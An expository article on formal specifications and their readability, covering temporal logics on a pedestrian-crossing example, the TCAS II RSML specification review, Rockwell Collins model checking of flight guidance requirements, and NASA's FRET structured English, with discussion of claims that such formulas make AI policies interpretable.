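# Formal specifications in industry and the claim that they make AI interpretable

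## What a formal specification is, and what it means to call one interpretable

A formal specification describes what a system must or may do, in a language with mathematically defined meaning. Engineers have used such specifications for decades, especially in aircraft software and railway signalling, and more recently in cloud computing. An AI system that acts in the world follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A policy learned through training is usually stored in a neural network as a very large set of numbers, which nobody can simply read. AI researchers have used the same specification languages to restate learned policies as logical formulas. They often call the result interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can read the formula and judge the behaviour.

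### One crossing, three descriptions

Suppose a pedestrian crossing has a push button, a light for cars and a walk light. A reasonable first specification is two English sentences: "Cars never have green while the walk light is on" and "Whenever somebody presses the button, the walk light eventually comes on."

An engineer might instead draw up a state machine, a model made of states and the conditions for moving between them. This one makes a move at every tick of a clock:

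| State | Car light | Walk light | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | green | off | Stop if somebody is pressing the button, otherwise Drive |
| Stop | red | off | Walk |
| Walk | red | on | Clear |
| Clear | red | off | Drive |

The English sentences also translate into linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic with operators for time that counts in steps. Its building blocks are predicates, statements that are true or false at a given moment. Three are enough here: *cars* (the cars have green), *walk* (the walk light is on) and *press* (somebody is pressing the button). The specification shrinks to two lines:

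G ¬(cars ∧ walk)

G (press → F walk)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬p | not p |
| p ∧ q | p and q |
| p → q | if p, then q (true whenever p is false) |
| G p | always: p holds now and at every later tick |
| F p | eventually: p holds now or at some later tick |
| X p | p holds at the next tick |
| p U q | until: q holds now or later, and p holds at every tick before that |

So the button formula means that at every tick, if somebody is pressing the button, the walk light is on at that tick or a later one. The definitions settle points that the English leaves open. F includes the present, so a press during the walk phase counts as answered even if the light is about to go out. Many people would accept "the wait lamp stays lit until the walk light comes on" at a crossing where the walk light never comes on, but the formula with U is false there.

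Robotics researchers often prefer signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical signals and time bounds to temporal logic. In STL, F[0,30] walk means that the walk light comes on within 30 seconds, and a predicate can be an inequality such as speed < 5. Other specification languages look more like programs. For example, engineers at Amazon describe state machines in TLA+, and the developers of train control software in Paris used the B method.

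### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a design or program satisfies its specification. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) uses M for what the system does and φ for what it should do, and the task is to show that M satisfies φ. Testing checks only some of the system's behaviours, whereas a proof covers all of them. For state machines, a program called a model checker can do the verification. It explores the model's behaviours and, if one of them breaks a property, prints a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in the violation.

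Let M be the state machine above. No state combines green for cars with a lit walk light, so the safety formula holds. Engineers call such a property, which must hold in every reachable state, an invariant. The button formula fails. Somebody presses during Drive, the machine passes through Stop and Walk, and a second person presses during Clear. The button has no effect in that state, so the machine returns to Drive and, if nobody presses again, stays there forever while the second person waits. A tester would have to press at exactly the wrong tick to see this. An easy fix is to make the machine go from Clear to Stop if somebody is pressing the button. Both formulas then hold, and a model checker would confirm it.

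The repaired crossing can still block the cars forever. If somebody presses the button during every Clear phase, the machine keeps cycling through Stop, Walk and Clear, and the cars never get green again. It still satisfies both formulas, because neither requires the cars to ever get green. A controller that froze with the walk light on would satisfy them too. The missing requirement is G F cars, which means "at every moment, the cars will get green again at some point". A model checker would immediately show that this machine violates it, but somebody has to think of writing the requirement first.

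Validation is checking whether the specification captures what people want. In 1984 Barry Boehm, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*, distinguished verification ("am I building the product right?") from validation ("am I building the right product?"). Usage varies, and *The role of formalism in system requirements* (Bruel, Ebersold and colleagues, 2019), for instance, counts checking an implementation against its requirements as validation. A proof that M satisfies φ cannot show that φ is wrong, because the proof takes φ as given. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

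Specifications can omit requirements in practice too. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI coding agents write security software together with machine-checked proofs, covering 49,280 proof obligations in all. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields when deriving session keys. Every proof still passed. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, appeared to work, but the first encrypted packet failed. In an encoder for a post-quantum encryption scheme, the agent hard-coded a value that was right only for the smallest version of the scheme, and only tests against published answers exposed the error. Philipp classifies the encoder error as a correct proof of a wrong specification. For both modules, though, the tool had proved only the absence of run-time errors such as overflows. Nobody had specified the correct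 key or encoding, so the specifications were incomplete rather than wrong.

### Four ways of reading a formula

"Reading" a specification can mean tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The easiest is recognising the symbols, such as knowing that F means "eventually". A harder one is checking whether a single trace, a record of which predicates were true at each tick, satisfies the formula. This requires care but no imagination, since the reader can work through the ticks one by one.

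It is harder still to say whether every behaviour that the formula allows is acceptable. There are usually infinitely many, so no number of good examples is enough to accept the formula, and the reader has to look for a bad one, which would be enough to reject it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, set people this task for a robot's plans and argue that it is closer to an operator's real work than matching single traces. Their participants knew the rules of the game that the robot had to win. The hardest task is noticing a missing requirement when nobody has supplied such rules. Nothing in the text represents that requirement, so the reader has to supply it from their own knowledge of crossings.

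Experts make mistakes at this last task even on tiny examples. Lahiri describes a specification for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It required every returned element to occur in both lists and no element to occur twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it didn't require the function to return every shared element, so a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. An automated check caught the omission by taking tests with known right answers, corrupting the answers, and checking whether the specification still accepted them. This was possible only because somebody had already written down the right answers.

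Some researchers avoid relying on users to judge formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) have a program propose formulas while the user only labels traces as acceptable or not. They never ask the user to approve a formula, because they don't expect non-experts to be able to judge whether it captures their intentions. In an example with a delivery robot, the user rejects the trace "pick up, pick up, deliver", which rules out every formula that would let the robot collect a second object before delivering the first. After 16 labels and one hint in plain language, the program arrives at the intended formula. The user was a simulation that never mislabels a trace, so the result doesn't show how well people would do.

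### What the claim of interpretability amounts to

The same paper opens by calling temporal logic "a compact and interpretable language". As Siu and colleagues reconstruct the claim, most or all of the numbers and terms in a specification have a meaning attached, and the whole is small enough for a person to understand. A neural network has neither property, because it has a great many parameters and nobody can say what a single weight in the middle means. Two people who disagree about a formula can also use the definitions to resolve their disagreement, which they often can't do with an English sentence. They can change one clause and work out what changes, or give the formula to a model checker.

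All this is true of the two crossing formulas, which allow a crossing where cars never move. Defined terms and brevity help people recognise symbols and check traces. The further claim that they help people judge all the allowed behaviours, or notice a gap, needs evidence from people. Siu and colleagues found no test with outside readers in any of the 25 papers they audited.

The mathematical definitions also don't specify what the predicates refer to. Logic fixes what G and F mean, but whoever wires the crossing decides whether *press* refers to a finger on the button or to a signal arriving at the controller. This problem is worse for formulas that a program has inferred from data. One that Siu and colleagues cite begins with G[470,491](z < 1.69), which means that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. Anyone can check that against a column of numbers, but a reader must know what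 z is and why 1.69 matters to judge whether it is a good thing.

A specification can relate to a learned policy in three ways, and a reader learns something different about the policy from each. Suppose a neural network runs the crossing and was trained to keep waiting times short.

Researchers may *extract* a formula from recordings of what the network does. The network keeps running and the formula is a summary, so the formula's value depends on its fidelity, or how closely it matches what the policy does. A formula can score well on one measure and match poorly on another. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) infers STL formulas that sort recorded movements of ships and robot arms into classes. Its classifier picks the class whose formulas fit a recording best, even if the fit is poor, so it can name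 the right class for a recording that violates a formula the class requires. On the paper's data, classification accuracy and satisfaction of the formulas diverged.

Alternatively, engineers may run a readable state machine, decision tree or short program instead of the network. Fidelity to the network then no longer matters for safety, because people can read exactly what runs. The resulting controller may be less capable than the network.

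They may instead *impose* a formula on the network. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) lists the usual ways: as a test after training, as the source of the reward or of a graded version of it, or as a monitor that can block actions while the system runs. Blocking is the strongest constraint, since a reward only encourages the network to satisfy the formula. Even a policy that satisfies its formula every time may do so for an uninteresting reason. If the button's wire is cut, *press* is never true at the controller, so G (press → F walk) holds even if the walk signal never comes on. Logicians say that the formula holds vacuously. Bacchiani shows the same thing in a small grid world, where an agent must reach a goal, avoid holes, and visit a "reset" square at some point after any visit to an "act" square. Two eight-move routes satisfy the formula. One visits act and then reset,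 while the other never visits act, so the rule about resetting never applies.

### What to ask of a case, and how far to trust the answer

When somebody reports that people checked a system by way of its specification, four questions bring out what happened.

- Who read the text?
- What did they compare it with?
- What did people find, and what did tools find?
- What tied the text to the running system?

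A traffic engineer reading the crossing formulas may struggle with the symbols but still ask about the cars, while a logician may follow the symbols but not think to ask about the cars. Having something to compare the text with can make the hardest reading task easier. A reader with the SSH standard open beside Philipp's code could have spotted the swapped fields by comparing two lines, without imagining an attack or a failure. The claim that "the specification revealed ten errors" could mean that a person read a line and objected ten times, or that a model checker printed ten counterexamples, and only the first is evidence about human reading. A proof, automatic code generation or a set of tests can link the specification to the running system, or there may be only an intention that the two match. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, states openly that its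 proofs concern the specification and that no proof links them to the code, which an AI assistant wrote.

The answers come from experience reports and controlled experiments. In an experience report, people who used a method on a real project describe how it went. Philipp's paper and the banking study are both experience reports. The banking study lists its weaknesses: no control condition, no independent replication, and one person who both wrote the specification and judged whether the results were correct. In a controlled experiment, comparable people do comparable tasks and one thing is varied. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a small one, in which seven master's students each did six verification tasks, three with an AI tool and three by hand. One group used the tool on the tasks the other group did by hand, so neither condition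 had all the stronger students or all the easier tasks.

Reports by adopters lean towards success, and the people who collect them know this. Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009), in *Verification and Formal Methods*, gathered data on 54 industrial projects, in 48 cases from people who had taken part. Respondents reported better quality in 92% of cases and worse quality in none. Only 10% offered any view on cost. Woodcock and colleagues call this a "highly biased sample", because they picked projects already known to use formal methods and because respondents tend to agree with the questioner and present themselves well. Ter Beek and colleagues deliberately chose successful applications and friendly testimonies to argue that universities should teach formal methods.

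This bias matters less for specific defects, such as the swapped key fields, which are defects regardless of how the author came to publish them. Success rates among volunteers and comparisons with what the project would have cost otherwise are much weaker evidence. Experiments give better comparisons, but they usually test beginners on small problems. The seven students, for example, had six weeks of practice with their specification language, and one of their tasks was to verify a program that reverses an array.

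## The TCAS II collision avoidance specification

In the early 1990s, pilots, airline representatives, equipment makers and government officials reviewed a formal specification of TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. The specification was several hundred pages long, and most of the reviewers were not software engineers. TCAS II is a device on airliners that detects nearby aircraft independently of air traffic control. When another aircraft comes close, TCAS II gives the pilots a traffic advisory, which helps them look for it. If a collision threatens, it gives a resolution advisory, which recommends a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed.

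### Three hundred pages of pseudocode

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, decided to develop TCAS II in 1981. The early requirements were in English and became hard to manage. Manufacturers wanted a strict definition to build to, so engineers at the research organisation MITRE wrote the collision avoidance logic in pseudocode, which looks like a program but isn't run by a computer. *Requirements specification for process-control systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) gives its length as about 300 pages. Every variable was global, so any part of the logic could change a value that any other part relied on. For about ten years, nobody had a higher-level description of what TCAS II was supposed to do.

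Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, asked people from the project how this changed. David Lubkowski, who had worked on the pseudocode at MITRE, traced the change to Boeing, which had found a "descent inhibit altitude change" error on its simulator and recommended an independent check of the requirements. The requirements committee at RTCA, an aviation standards body, concluded that it needed a formalism people could understand.

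In 1990 the committee began writing a requirements document in English. At about the same time, Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, which had been looking for a real system to try its safety analysis on, started an experimental formal specification. In January 1991 the committee adopted the formal version and abandoned the English one. An FAA official told Craigen and colleagues that people had continually found fault with the earlier English specifications.

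### Describing aircraft instead of a program

Leveson's group wrote a black-box specification, which relates the collision avoidance computer's outputs to its present and past inputs and leaves out how the software should compute those outputs. The model's states stand for conditions in the world, such as the altitude layer of the pilot's own aircraft or the danger that each of up to 30 other aircraft poses. The pseudocode also contained flags and subroutines, which have no meaning outside a program.

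The group's reason was what it called semantic distance. *Making Formal Methods Practical*, a later paper by Zimmerman, Rodriguez, Leveson and others, loosely defines this as the effort it takes to translate one model into another. An expert who reviews requirements compares the text with their own idea of how the aircraft should behave. If the text is about flags, the expert first has to work out what each flag means for the aircraft, and may get that wrong. If it is about intruding aircraft and altitudes, the expert can compare directly. This makes more work for programmers, because a black-box description is further from the code. Leveson and colleagues accepted that because errors in requirements are common and few tools can find them. They drew the distances as labelled arrows in a diagram but didn't measure them, so semantic distance was a design principle in this project rather than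 a finding.

The group started with Statecharts, David Harel's graphical language for state machines, in which states can contain other states and several machines can run side by side. This lets diagrams showing about 100 states, on five pages, represent a full model with at least 10⁴⁰. The group made so many changes in response to reviewers' comments that it eventually renamed the language RSML (Requirements State Machine Language).

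The designers had hidden as much detail as possible at each level to make the document digestible. Some of those comments showed that this had the opposite effect, because conditions that referred to states on another page became very difficult to understand. The final document mostly has two levels, with fold-out diagrams that readers can keep in view and a page number attached to every name defined on another page.

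### Reading one table

The conditions for moving between states caused even more trouble. The group first wrote them in predicate calculus, the standard symbolic notation of logic. Its members found this natural, but the reviewers did not and told them to find another notation. Replacing the symbols with English phrases barely helped, because the "and", "or" and "not" were still nested. On the third attempt, the group used a grid that it named an AND/OR table. While working on the new notation, the group found logical errors in its earlier formulas.

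TCAS II sorts the aircraft it tracks into four classes: Threat, Potential-Threat, Proximate-Traffic and Other-Traffic. An aircraft becomes a Threat only if it is airborne, reports its altitude, and passes both a range test and an altitude test. The table below gives a condition for moving an aircraft from Threat directly to Other-Traffic, the lowest class.

| Condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
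| Altitude reporting is lost | T | T | T | · |
| Bearing is valid | F | · | T | · |
| Range is valid | · | F | T | · |
| Proximate-Traffic condition holds | · | · | F | · |
| Potential-Threat condition holds | · | · | F | · |
| Other aircraft is on the ground | · | · | · | T |

T means the statement must be true, F means it must be false, and a dot means it can be either. A column is satisfied if all its entries match the situation, and the transition may happen if at least one column is satisfied. Column 1, for instance, is the formula *lost* ∧ ¬*bearing*.

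Suppose an airborne intruder has just stopped reporting its altitude. Its range and bearing are still valid, and it meets the Potential-Threat condition. Column 1 fails because the bearing is valid, and column 2 fails because the range is valid. Column 3 fails on its fifth row, and column 4 fails because the intruder is in the air. So this transition doesn't happen, and a different one moves the intruder to Potential-Threat.

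A reader can also check the table for missing cases. If an airborne intruder has lost altitude reporting, the four middle rows allow 16 combinations of true and false. Thirteen satisfy column 1, 2 or 3. In the other three, range and bearing are valid and the intruder still qualifies for at least one of the two middle classes. So the table leaves no gap as long as other transitions cover those three.

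Column 1 has a dot in the Potential-Threat row, so an intruder that loses both altitude reporting and bearing drops to the lowest class even if it is close enough to be a Potential-Threat. Someone who knows what pilots can do with a warning that has no direction might be able to judge whether that is acceptable, but it can't be settled by logic. Leveson and colleagues observed that omissions became apparent when experts had to consider each dot explicitly.

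A reader can't learn everything from one page, however. The Potential-Threat condition is a table on another page, and two of its five rows refer to further tests. An intruder can also stop being a Threat by failing the range test twice in a row, but a separate transition covers that case, so anyone who saw only the table above might think the group had forgotten it.

### What the reviewers found

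According to Leveson and colleagues, reviewers quickly found errors in the group's first representation of the system after a ten-minute tutorial on the notation. Experts who knew little or nothing about computers were among those who found errors. The diagrams helped reviewers find some kinds of error, and the tables helped with others. But the researchers did not count the errors or describe any of them, so readers cannot tell whether they were clerical mistakes or dangerous behaviour.

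They give one example of an open question. Each input had a standard entry, with fields for its range, units and what to do with invalid values. In the entry for another aircraft's radio address, the group noted that nobody had decided how to handle duplicate or out-of-range addresses if the administrative procedures for assigning them failed. The pseudocode ignored such cases.

An independent team compared the specification with the pseudocode. The FAA official expected the comparison to take eight months and 15 person-years. Many discrepancies the team reported led to no change in the RSML text, because they reflected quirks of the pseudocode's design rather than requirements.

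### What the tools found

Programs can check some properties of a specification without any information about aircraft. *On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, an experience report on a prototype tool, describes two. A specification is complete if it gives a response to every possible input and sequence of inputs, and consistent if it contains no conflicting requirements or unintended choices. The tool reduces both checks to determining whether large logical expressions are always true.

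Mats Heimdahl and Leveson applied this kind of analysis to TCAS II. In early drafts they found transitions that let the system either raise or lower its sensitivity level, which sets the size of the protected airspace around the aircraft, under the same conditions. *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (Chan, Anderson et al., 1998) explains why the method could also produce false alarms. The method compared the conditions of two transitions without working out which states the system could reach. It also treated statements such as "altitude above 10,050 feet" and "altitude below 1,950 feet" as unrelated, so it could warn that both might be true at once.

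Chan and colleagues used a model checker instead. They translated a large part of a March 1993 draft, simplifying the model of the other aircraft. The resulting model had about 1.4 × 10⁶⁵ states, and each check took one to seven minutes.

| Property | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting transitions never compete | False | Known sensitivity-level conflict in an earlier draft, absent from a later one |
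| The eight cases that define the displayed vertical speed never overlap | False at first | False alarm from the simplified model of the other aircraft |
| The system always finishes responding to an input | True | |
| No advice to descend below 1,000 feet | True | |
| No advice to descend faster below 1,450 feet | False | Typing error in a condition |
| Advice to climb comes with a target of at least 1,500 feet per minute upwards | False | Contradictory outputs |

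The typing error was a ">" in place of a "≤", so the system blocked the dangerous advice for only one step. The model checker produced a counterexample, but according to a footnote, the researchers had spotted the error by eye while translating the specification into another language. Translating it had forced them to read it line by line.

The tool's discovery of the contradictory outputs is more impressive. TCAS II first advises a descent, then a faster one at 2,500 feet per minute. A moment later it calculates that climbing would give more separation and changes its advisory to "climb", but the displayed target is still a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, nobody had noticed this before. To find it by reading the specification, someone would have had to combine several tables and follow them through three successive situations.

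The independent comparison of the collision avoidance logic was finished by November 1992, so these two defects had survived it unless a later edit introduced them. Chan and colleagues had no access to later versions, so it is unknown whether the defects remained. They took the properties to check from published documents and their own knowledge of the system. The model didn't include pilots or moving aircraft, so it couldn't be used to show that two planes would miss each other if both crews followed TCAS instructions.

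### Events that readers could not follow

The table for leaving the Threat class gives the conditions but not when TCAS II evaluates them. RSML specifies this with internal events, which are signals that one part of the specification broadcasts to all the others. Air-Status-Evaluated-Event triggers the transition, which then generates Intruder-Status-Evaluated-Event, and that event may trigger other transitions. Leveson and colleagues compare events to the parentheses in algebra because they serve only to fix the order of evaluation.

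The group had already changed how Statecharts handles events. Under the existing rules, a transition that a reader would expect to fire could fail to do so because a reaction to a later event had happened first. RSML finishes all reactions to one event before handling the events they generate. The researchers chose this rule because it is easier to follow, even though it allows chains of events that never end. The model checker later confirmed that the TCAS II draft had no such chain.

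Even so, the overall sequence was still hard to follow. The group had to deliver parts of the specification before it was happy with the notation, and it added an appendix listing where each event came from and what it triggered. Zimmerman and colleagues later reported that nearly all the errors found in the final specification related to internal events, and that reviewing such specifications was extremely difficult and error-prone. They dropped events from the group's next language, SpecTRM-RL.

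These errors were in the final text, so earlier reviews had missed them. Events may have caused a smaller share of the errors overall, but ones that were harder to find. Either way, the finding fits the idea of semantic distance. A pilot knows what it means for an aircraft to be on the ground, but has no mental picture of an Air-Status-Evaluated-Event to check the specification against.

### Requirements recovered from code

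Leveson's group had to work backwards from the pseudocode, and found that it contained the basic information but not the intent. When the pseudocode did something odd, the researchers couldn't always tell whether it was intended or an accident of programming. Nobody had recorded decisions and the reasons for them during the 15 years of development. By 1992 the people responsible for TCAS II were trying to reconstruct those reasons from old memos and colleagues' memories.

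The group sometimes had to copy features it knew were mistakes, because the new specification had to match systems that were already flying and that the FAA had certified against the pseudocode. The researchers first built "a nice, simple model" and then complicated it to reproduce errors and poor decisions. They believed a specification written from scratch would have been much simpler. Reviewers who objected to a table could therefore be right about what TCAS II should do and still not get the table changed.

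People also disagreed about how much of the old design remained in the specification. Manufacturers wanted a more abstract one that left them free to build the system their own way, and Lubkowski found the existing text too detailed. The FAA official thought it was detailed enough for the independent check. Leveson replied that the text described only externally visible behaviour and was no more detailed than the English version it had replaced.

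For the original system, the pseudocode linked the specification to the product. Each transition in the specification referred to the corresponding pseudocode passage, and the independent team compared the two. The link was closer for Version 7, the next generation of the logic, which engineers specified in RSML. *Independent validation and verification of the TCAS II collision avoidance subsystem* (Abdul-Baki, Baldwin and Rudel, 1999) describes tests of the safety-critical software based on that specification. The successor system, ACAS X, takes its advice from a policy computed by optimisation.

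### How good is the evidence that people could read it?

The people who reported that RSML was readable had also designed it and written the specification. Craigen and colleagues, who had no such stake, concluded that everyone involved preferred RSML to the pseudocode. But they interviewed only Leveson, Lubkowski and the FAA official about the project, and heard from one pilot, whose reply didn't mention the specification. They considered the apparent gains in quality too subjective to rate, and the independent comparison was still under way at the time.

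Britt (1994), who was at MITRE and outside the group that designed the language, credited the approach in *Case study* with better assurance of safety in product review, certification and functional testing. The committee's 1991 decision is stronger evidence than any of these opinions. Its members were already writing a specification in ordinary English and gave it up for one in an unfamiliar notation. This shows that they preferred to work with the new specification, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have found in the English one.

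Many of the reviewers had also worked on collision avoidance for years, so they knew what the tables should contain, and their complaints had shaped the notation. Ten minutes of instruction may not be enough for an engineer who is new to both the language and the system.

Reading one table is also much easier than understanding the whole document. Zimmerman and colleagues had aerospace students spend about eight person-months specifying a vertical flight control system like the MD-11 airliner's in SpecTRM-RL. They found the model easy to read in reasonable chunks, but keeping an accurate picture of the entire system in mind was "challenging, if not impossible". They thought the English specification they had started from was worse.

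Leveson and colleagues described their central claim, that people find more errors in a specification close to their own mental model, as a hypothesis that still needed experimental validation. Nobody on the TCAS II project tested it by giving comparable reviewers the same requirements in two notations and counting the errors they found. *Investigating the Readability of Formal Specification Languages* (Zimmerman 2001) reports a later experiment by a member of the group on which features make such languages readable.

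## Flight guidance requirements at Rockwell Collins and NASA's structured English

Most avionics engineers write requirements as English sentences containing the word "shall". In the early 2000s, researchers at the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota and NASA kept such sentences but also built a formal specification. In *Proving the Shalls*, Miller, Tribble and colleagues report the results of checking every sentence against the specification.

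Their example was a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with what the pilot wants and computes pitch and roll commands. They specified its mode logic, which determines what guides the aircraft. In Heading Select mode, for instance, the aircraft follows a compass heading the pilot has chosen. The system has identical left and right sides. Usually only one is active, while the other copies its state as a backup. Nobody flew the system, but the team made it representative of real ones in size and complexity.

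### One sentence in three forms

One requirement was that if Heading Select mode is not selected, pressing the HDG switch shall select it.

The team also wrote an executable model in RSML-e, a version of the TCAS II language RSML without the internal events that had caused so much trouble. The model is about 160 pages long, with 41 inputs and 16 small state machines. A much simplified version of the part for Heading Select might look like this, where the first row that applies decides:

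| Situation | Heading Select becomes |
|---|---|
| This side is inactive | whatever it is on the other side |
| Another event selects a different mode | off |
| The pilot presses the HDG switch | on |
| Anything else | what it was before |

For the third form, the team translated the English by hand into computation tree logic (CTL), a relative of LTL in which AG means "in every reachable state" and AX means "in every possible next state". In the format they used, the sentence becomes

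AG(¬*heading* → AX(*switch* → *heading*))

where *heading* means that the mode is on and *switch* means that the pilot has just pressed the switch. If the mode is off, it has to be on after any step in which the pilot presses the switch.

The table violates this formula in two cases. If this side is inactive, the first row applies and the switch does nothing. If this side is active but another event selects a different mode at the same instant, the second row applies and Heading Select stays off. Model checking revealed both problems in the full model.

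The team decided that the model was right and corrected the sentence by adding two conditions, that this side is active and that no higher-priority event occurs at the same time. Miller and colleagues admit that the new sentence is harder to read, and that the first condition probably added little because engineers already know that an inactive side ignores switches. The second was more important because somebody now had to define "higher priority". In the model, 21 relevant inputs could all change in a single step, and some combinations led to an unsafe state. The team wrote a priority order with up to eleven levels, which engineers then reviewed.

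### Where the errors were

The team eventually translated all 281 requirements into CTL, taking a few minutes for each, and the model checker checked them all in less than an hour. Most of the time went into building the model, which took several weeks even though the team had worked on the same mode logic in earlier studies.

Miller and colleagues don't say how many errors they found, but they describe where they found them. While building the model, before running a model checker, the team noticed that some of the English sentences were "just wrong". More often, the sentences needed reorganising. The model also had errors that simulation had not caught, such as ways for two modes to be active at once.

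A program converted the model into the model checker's language, but people translated the English requirements into the 281 formulas. The paper doesn't separate their mistakes from faults in the English, so it's harder to tell how many errors were in the translation. If a mistranslated formula is false for the model, the checker produces a counterexample and somebody will look at it. A mistranslated formula that is true for the model passes, which makes the English sentence beside it look verified.

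The team also searched for problems that the requirements didn't mention, such as buttons that do nothing. Using a theorem prover, they tried to show that pressing the flight director switch always turns the guidance cues on the pilot's display on or off. The proof failed for the case where the aircraft is flying too fast because, according to the specification, the system then ignores the switch if the cues are already on. After the team added this exception to the theorem, the proof succeeded in under ten seconds. A graduate student with no avionics experience did most of the proofs in the study, but deciding whether a pilot should be able to turn off the cues during an overspeed requires knowledge of cockpits.

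### Flying the specification

Because RSML-e is executable, the team could connect the model to a simulated flight deck with two guidance systems, displays and a control panel. A pilot could press HDG on such a panel, see which mode comes on, and compare the specification with aircraft they had flown, without reading any of the 160 pages.

Like testing, though, simulation covers only some behaviours. The team ran simulations throughout the modelling work and still missed errors that the model checker later found. The developers themselves used the simulator. Miller and colleagues recommend that customers try such models early, but they don't report what any pilot found.

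Rockwell Collins went on to use model checking on real products. Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, gives these results:

| System | Properties checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Mode logic of the FCS 5000 flight control system | not given | 26, of which the model checker found 17 |
| Window manager for ADGS-2100 cockpit displays | 563 | 98 |
| Redundancy logic of a Lockheed Martin drone | 62 | 12 |

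For the two Rockwell Collins products, the tools translated the same diagrams that engineers used to generate code, so the specification and the product could not easily diverge. The display developers learned to write their own properties and interpret the counterexamples. Miller says engineers can learn this kind of model checking with a couple of days' training and some mentoring.

On the drone, a separate team spent almost 50% more time testing the same logic and found no errors. This wasn't a full test programme, though, and none of the six errors that Lockheed Martin rated for severity could affect flight safety. Two other errors led to changes in the requirements.

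People had a much larger role in checking the AAMP7G, a Rockwell Collins microprocessor that keeps data of different security levels apart. Engineers had modelled it by hand, so nothing automatic connected the model to the chip. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency first checked that the security theorem was the right one. The review then matched every line of trusted microcode with the model, and every line of the model with the microcode. This was possible because the engineers had made the model correspond almost exactly to the device, even though that made the proof harder.

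### NASA's structured English

NASA's Ames Research Center develops the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), which automates the step that Miller's team did by hand. Users write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH, and FRET translates them into temporal logic. The example below is from *Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026), which formalises requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed.

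| Field | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | the mode in which the requirement applies | (omitted) |
| Condition | what triggers it | upon loss_of_user_tracking |
| Component (compulsory) | what has to act | Robot |
| Shall (compulsory) | marks a requirement | shall |
| Probability | how likely the response must be | (omitted) |
| Timing | when the response must hold | immediately |
| Response (compulsory) | what must be true | satisfy motion_stopped |

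With shorter names, FRET's formula is

G((¬*lost* ∧ X *lost*) → X *stopped*) ∧ (*lost* → *stopped*)

The first half means that if the robot has not lost track of the user now but has at the next tick, it must be stopped at that tick. The second half covers the case where it has lost track at the start.

This requirement is weaker than it looks because "upon" refers to the moment when a condition becomes true. The robot could stop at that tick and start moving again at the next one, while the user's location is still unknown, and the formula would hold. "Whenever" gives G(*lost* → *stopped*), which rules this out. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) added "whenever" and the probability field to FRET. Both versions sound natural in English, so a reader who has never seen the formula has little reason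 to suspect a difference.

To help with this, FRET displays an explanation of the requirement and, for requirements without probabilities, a diagram of when the requirement is in force and what starts and stops it. It also has a simulator for trying a requirement on example behaviours. An engineer who worked with Mavridou and colleagues said that conditions and modes go beyond a novice's intuition, and that the simulator and descriptions were "very helpful". For the dressing robot, three ticks are enough to expose the problem (tracking, then lost and stopped, then lost and moving), but the writer has to think of trying them.

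The translation can also be wrong. FRET stores a formula for each of 560 combinations of options and inserts the writer's variables. In an early version of the new formulas, a requirement that applied during a mode had no effect if the mode never ended. Mavridou and colleagues, who know temporal logic well, think a person inspecting the formula could easily have missed this error. They found it by automatically comparing the formulas with separately computed answers on random models. Such checks are more important when a language model does the translation. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues use a language model to turn ordinary English into structured English and then into temporal logic, and report that language models often produce incorrect translations.

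### FRET in industry

In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues used FRET on an aircraft engine controller with United Technologies Research Center in Ireland. They started with 14 English requirements and 20 test cases. After ten months of hour-long monthly meetings, they had 42 requirements in FRETISH.

The first English requirement was that under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, the controller shall satisfy its control objectives. The researchers initially made each phrase a true-or-false variable, which led them to ask what the phrases meant. "Sensor faults" covered missing readings and readings too far from the nominal value. "Control objectives" meant settling time, overshoot and steady-state error. Much of this detail came from conversations and wasn't in any document. The engineers, who already knew other formal tools, found the new requirements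 "much more clear" and said that FRET "forces you to think about the actual meaning".

All 14 initial FRETISH requirements left out the timing, and FRET treats missing timing as "eventually". A controller that missed its objectives for an hour and then recovered would have satisfied them. The 28 more detailed requirements have explicit "until" clauses but are much harder to read, because FRET restricts only the overall sentence structure, and the conditions inside it can still be long logical expressions. One of these requirements, which the industrial partner had checked for errors and omissions, expresses "tracking pilot commands" partly as *pilotInput => setThrust = V2*, where => means "implies". Read literally, this part of the condition also holds when the pilot has given no input, since the first half of the implication is then false.

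Mavridou and colleagues worked with the aerospace group RTX on 21 requirements for an aircraft that taxis, takes off and lands by itself. Over several months, they spent about 30 hours discussing with a partner who knew formal logic whether the formal versions matched the intended meaning. In one published requirement, the English version gives a probability of detecting a runway incursion greater than "0.99%", while the FRETISH version has 0.9999. Anyone comparing the two can see the discrepancy, but FRET would accept either number.

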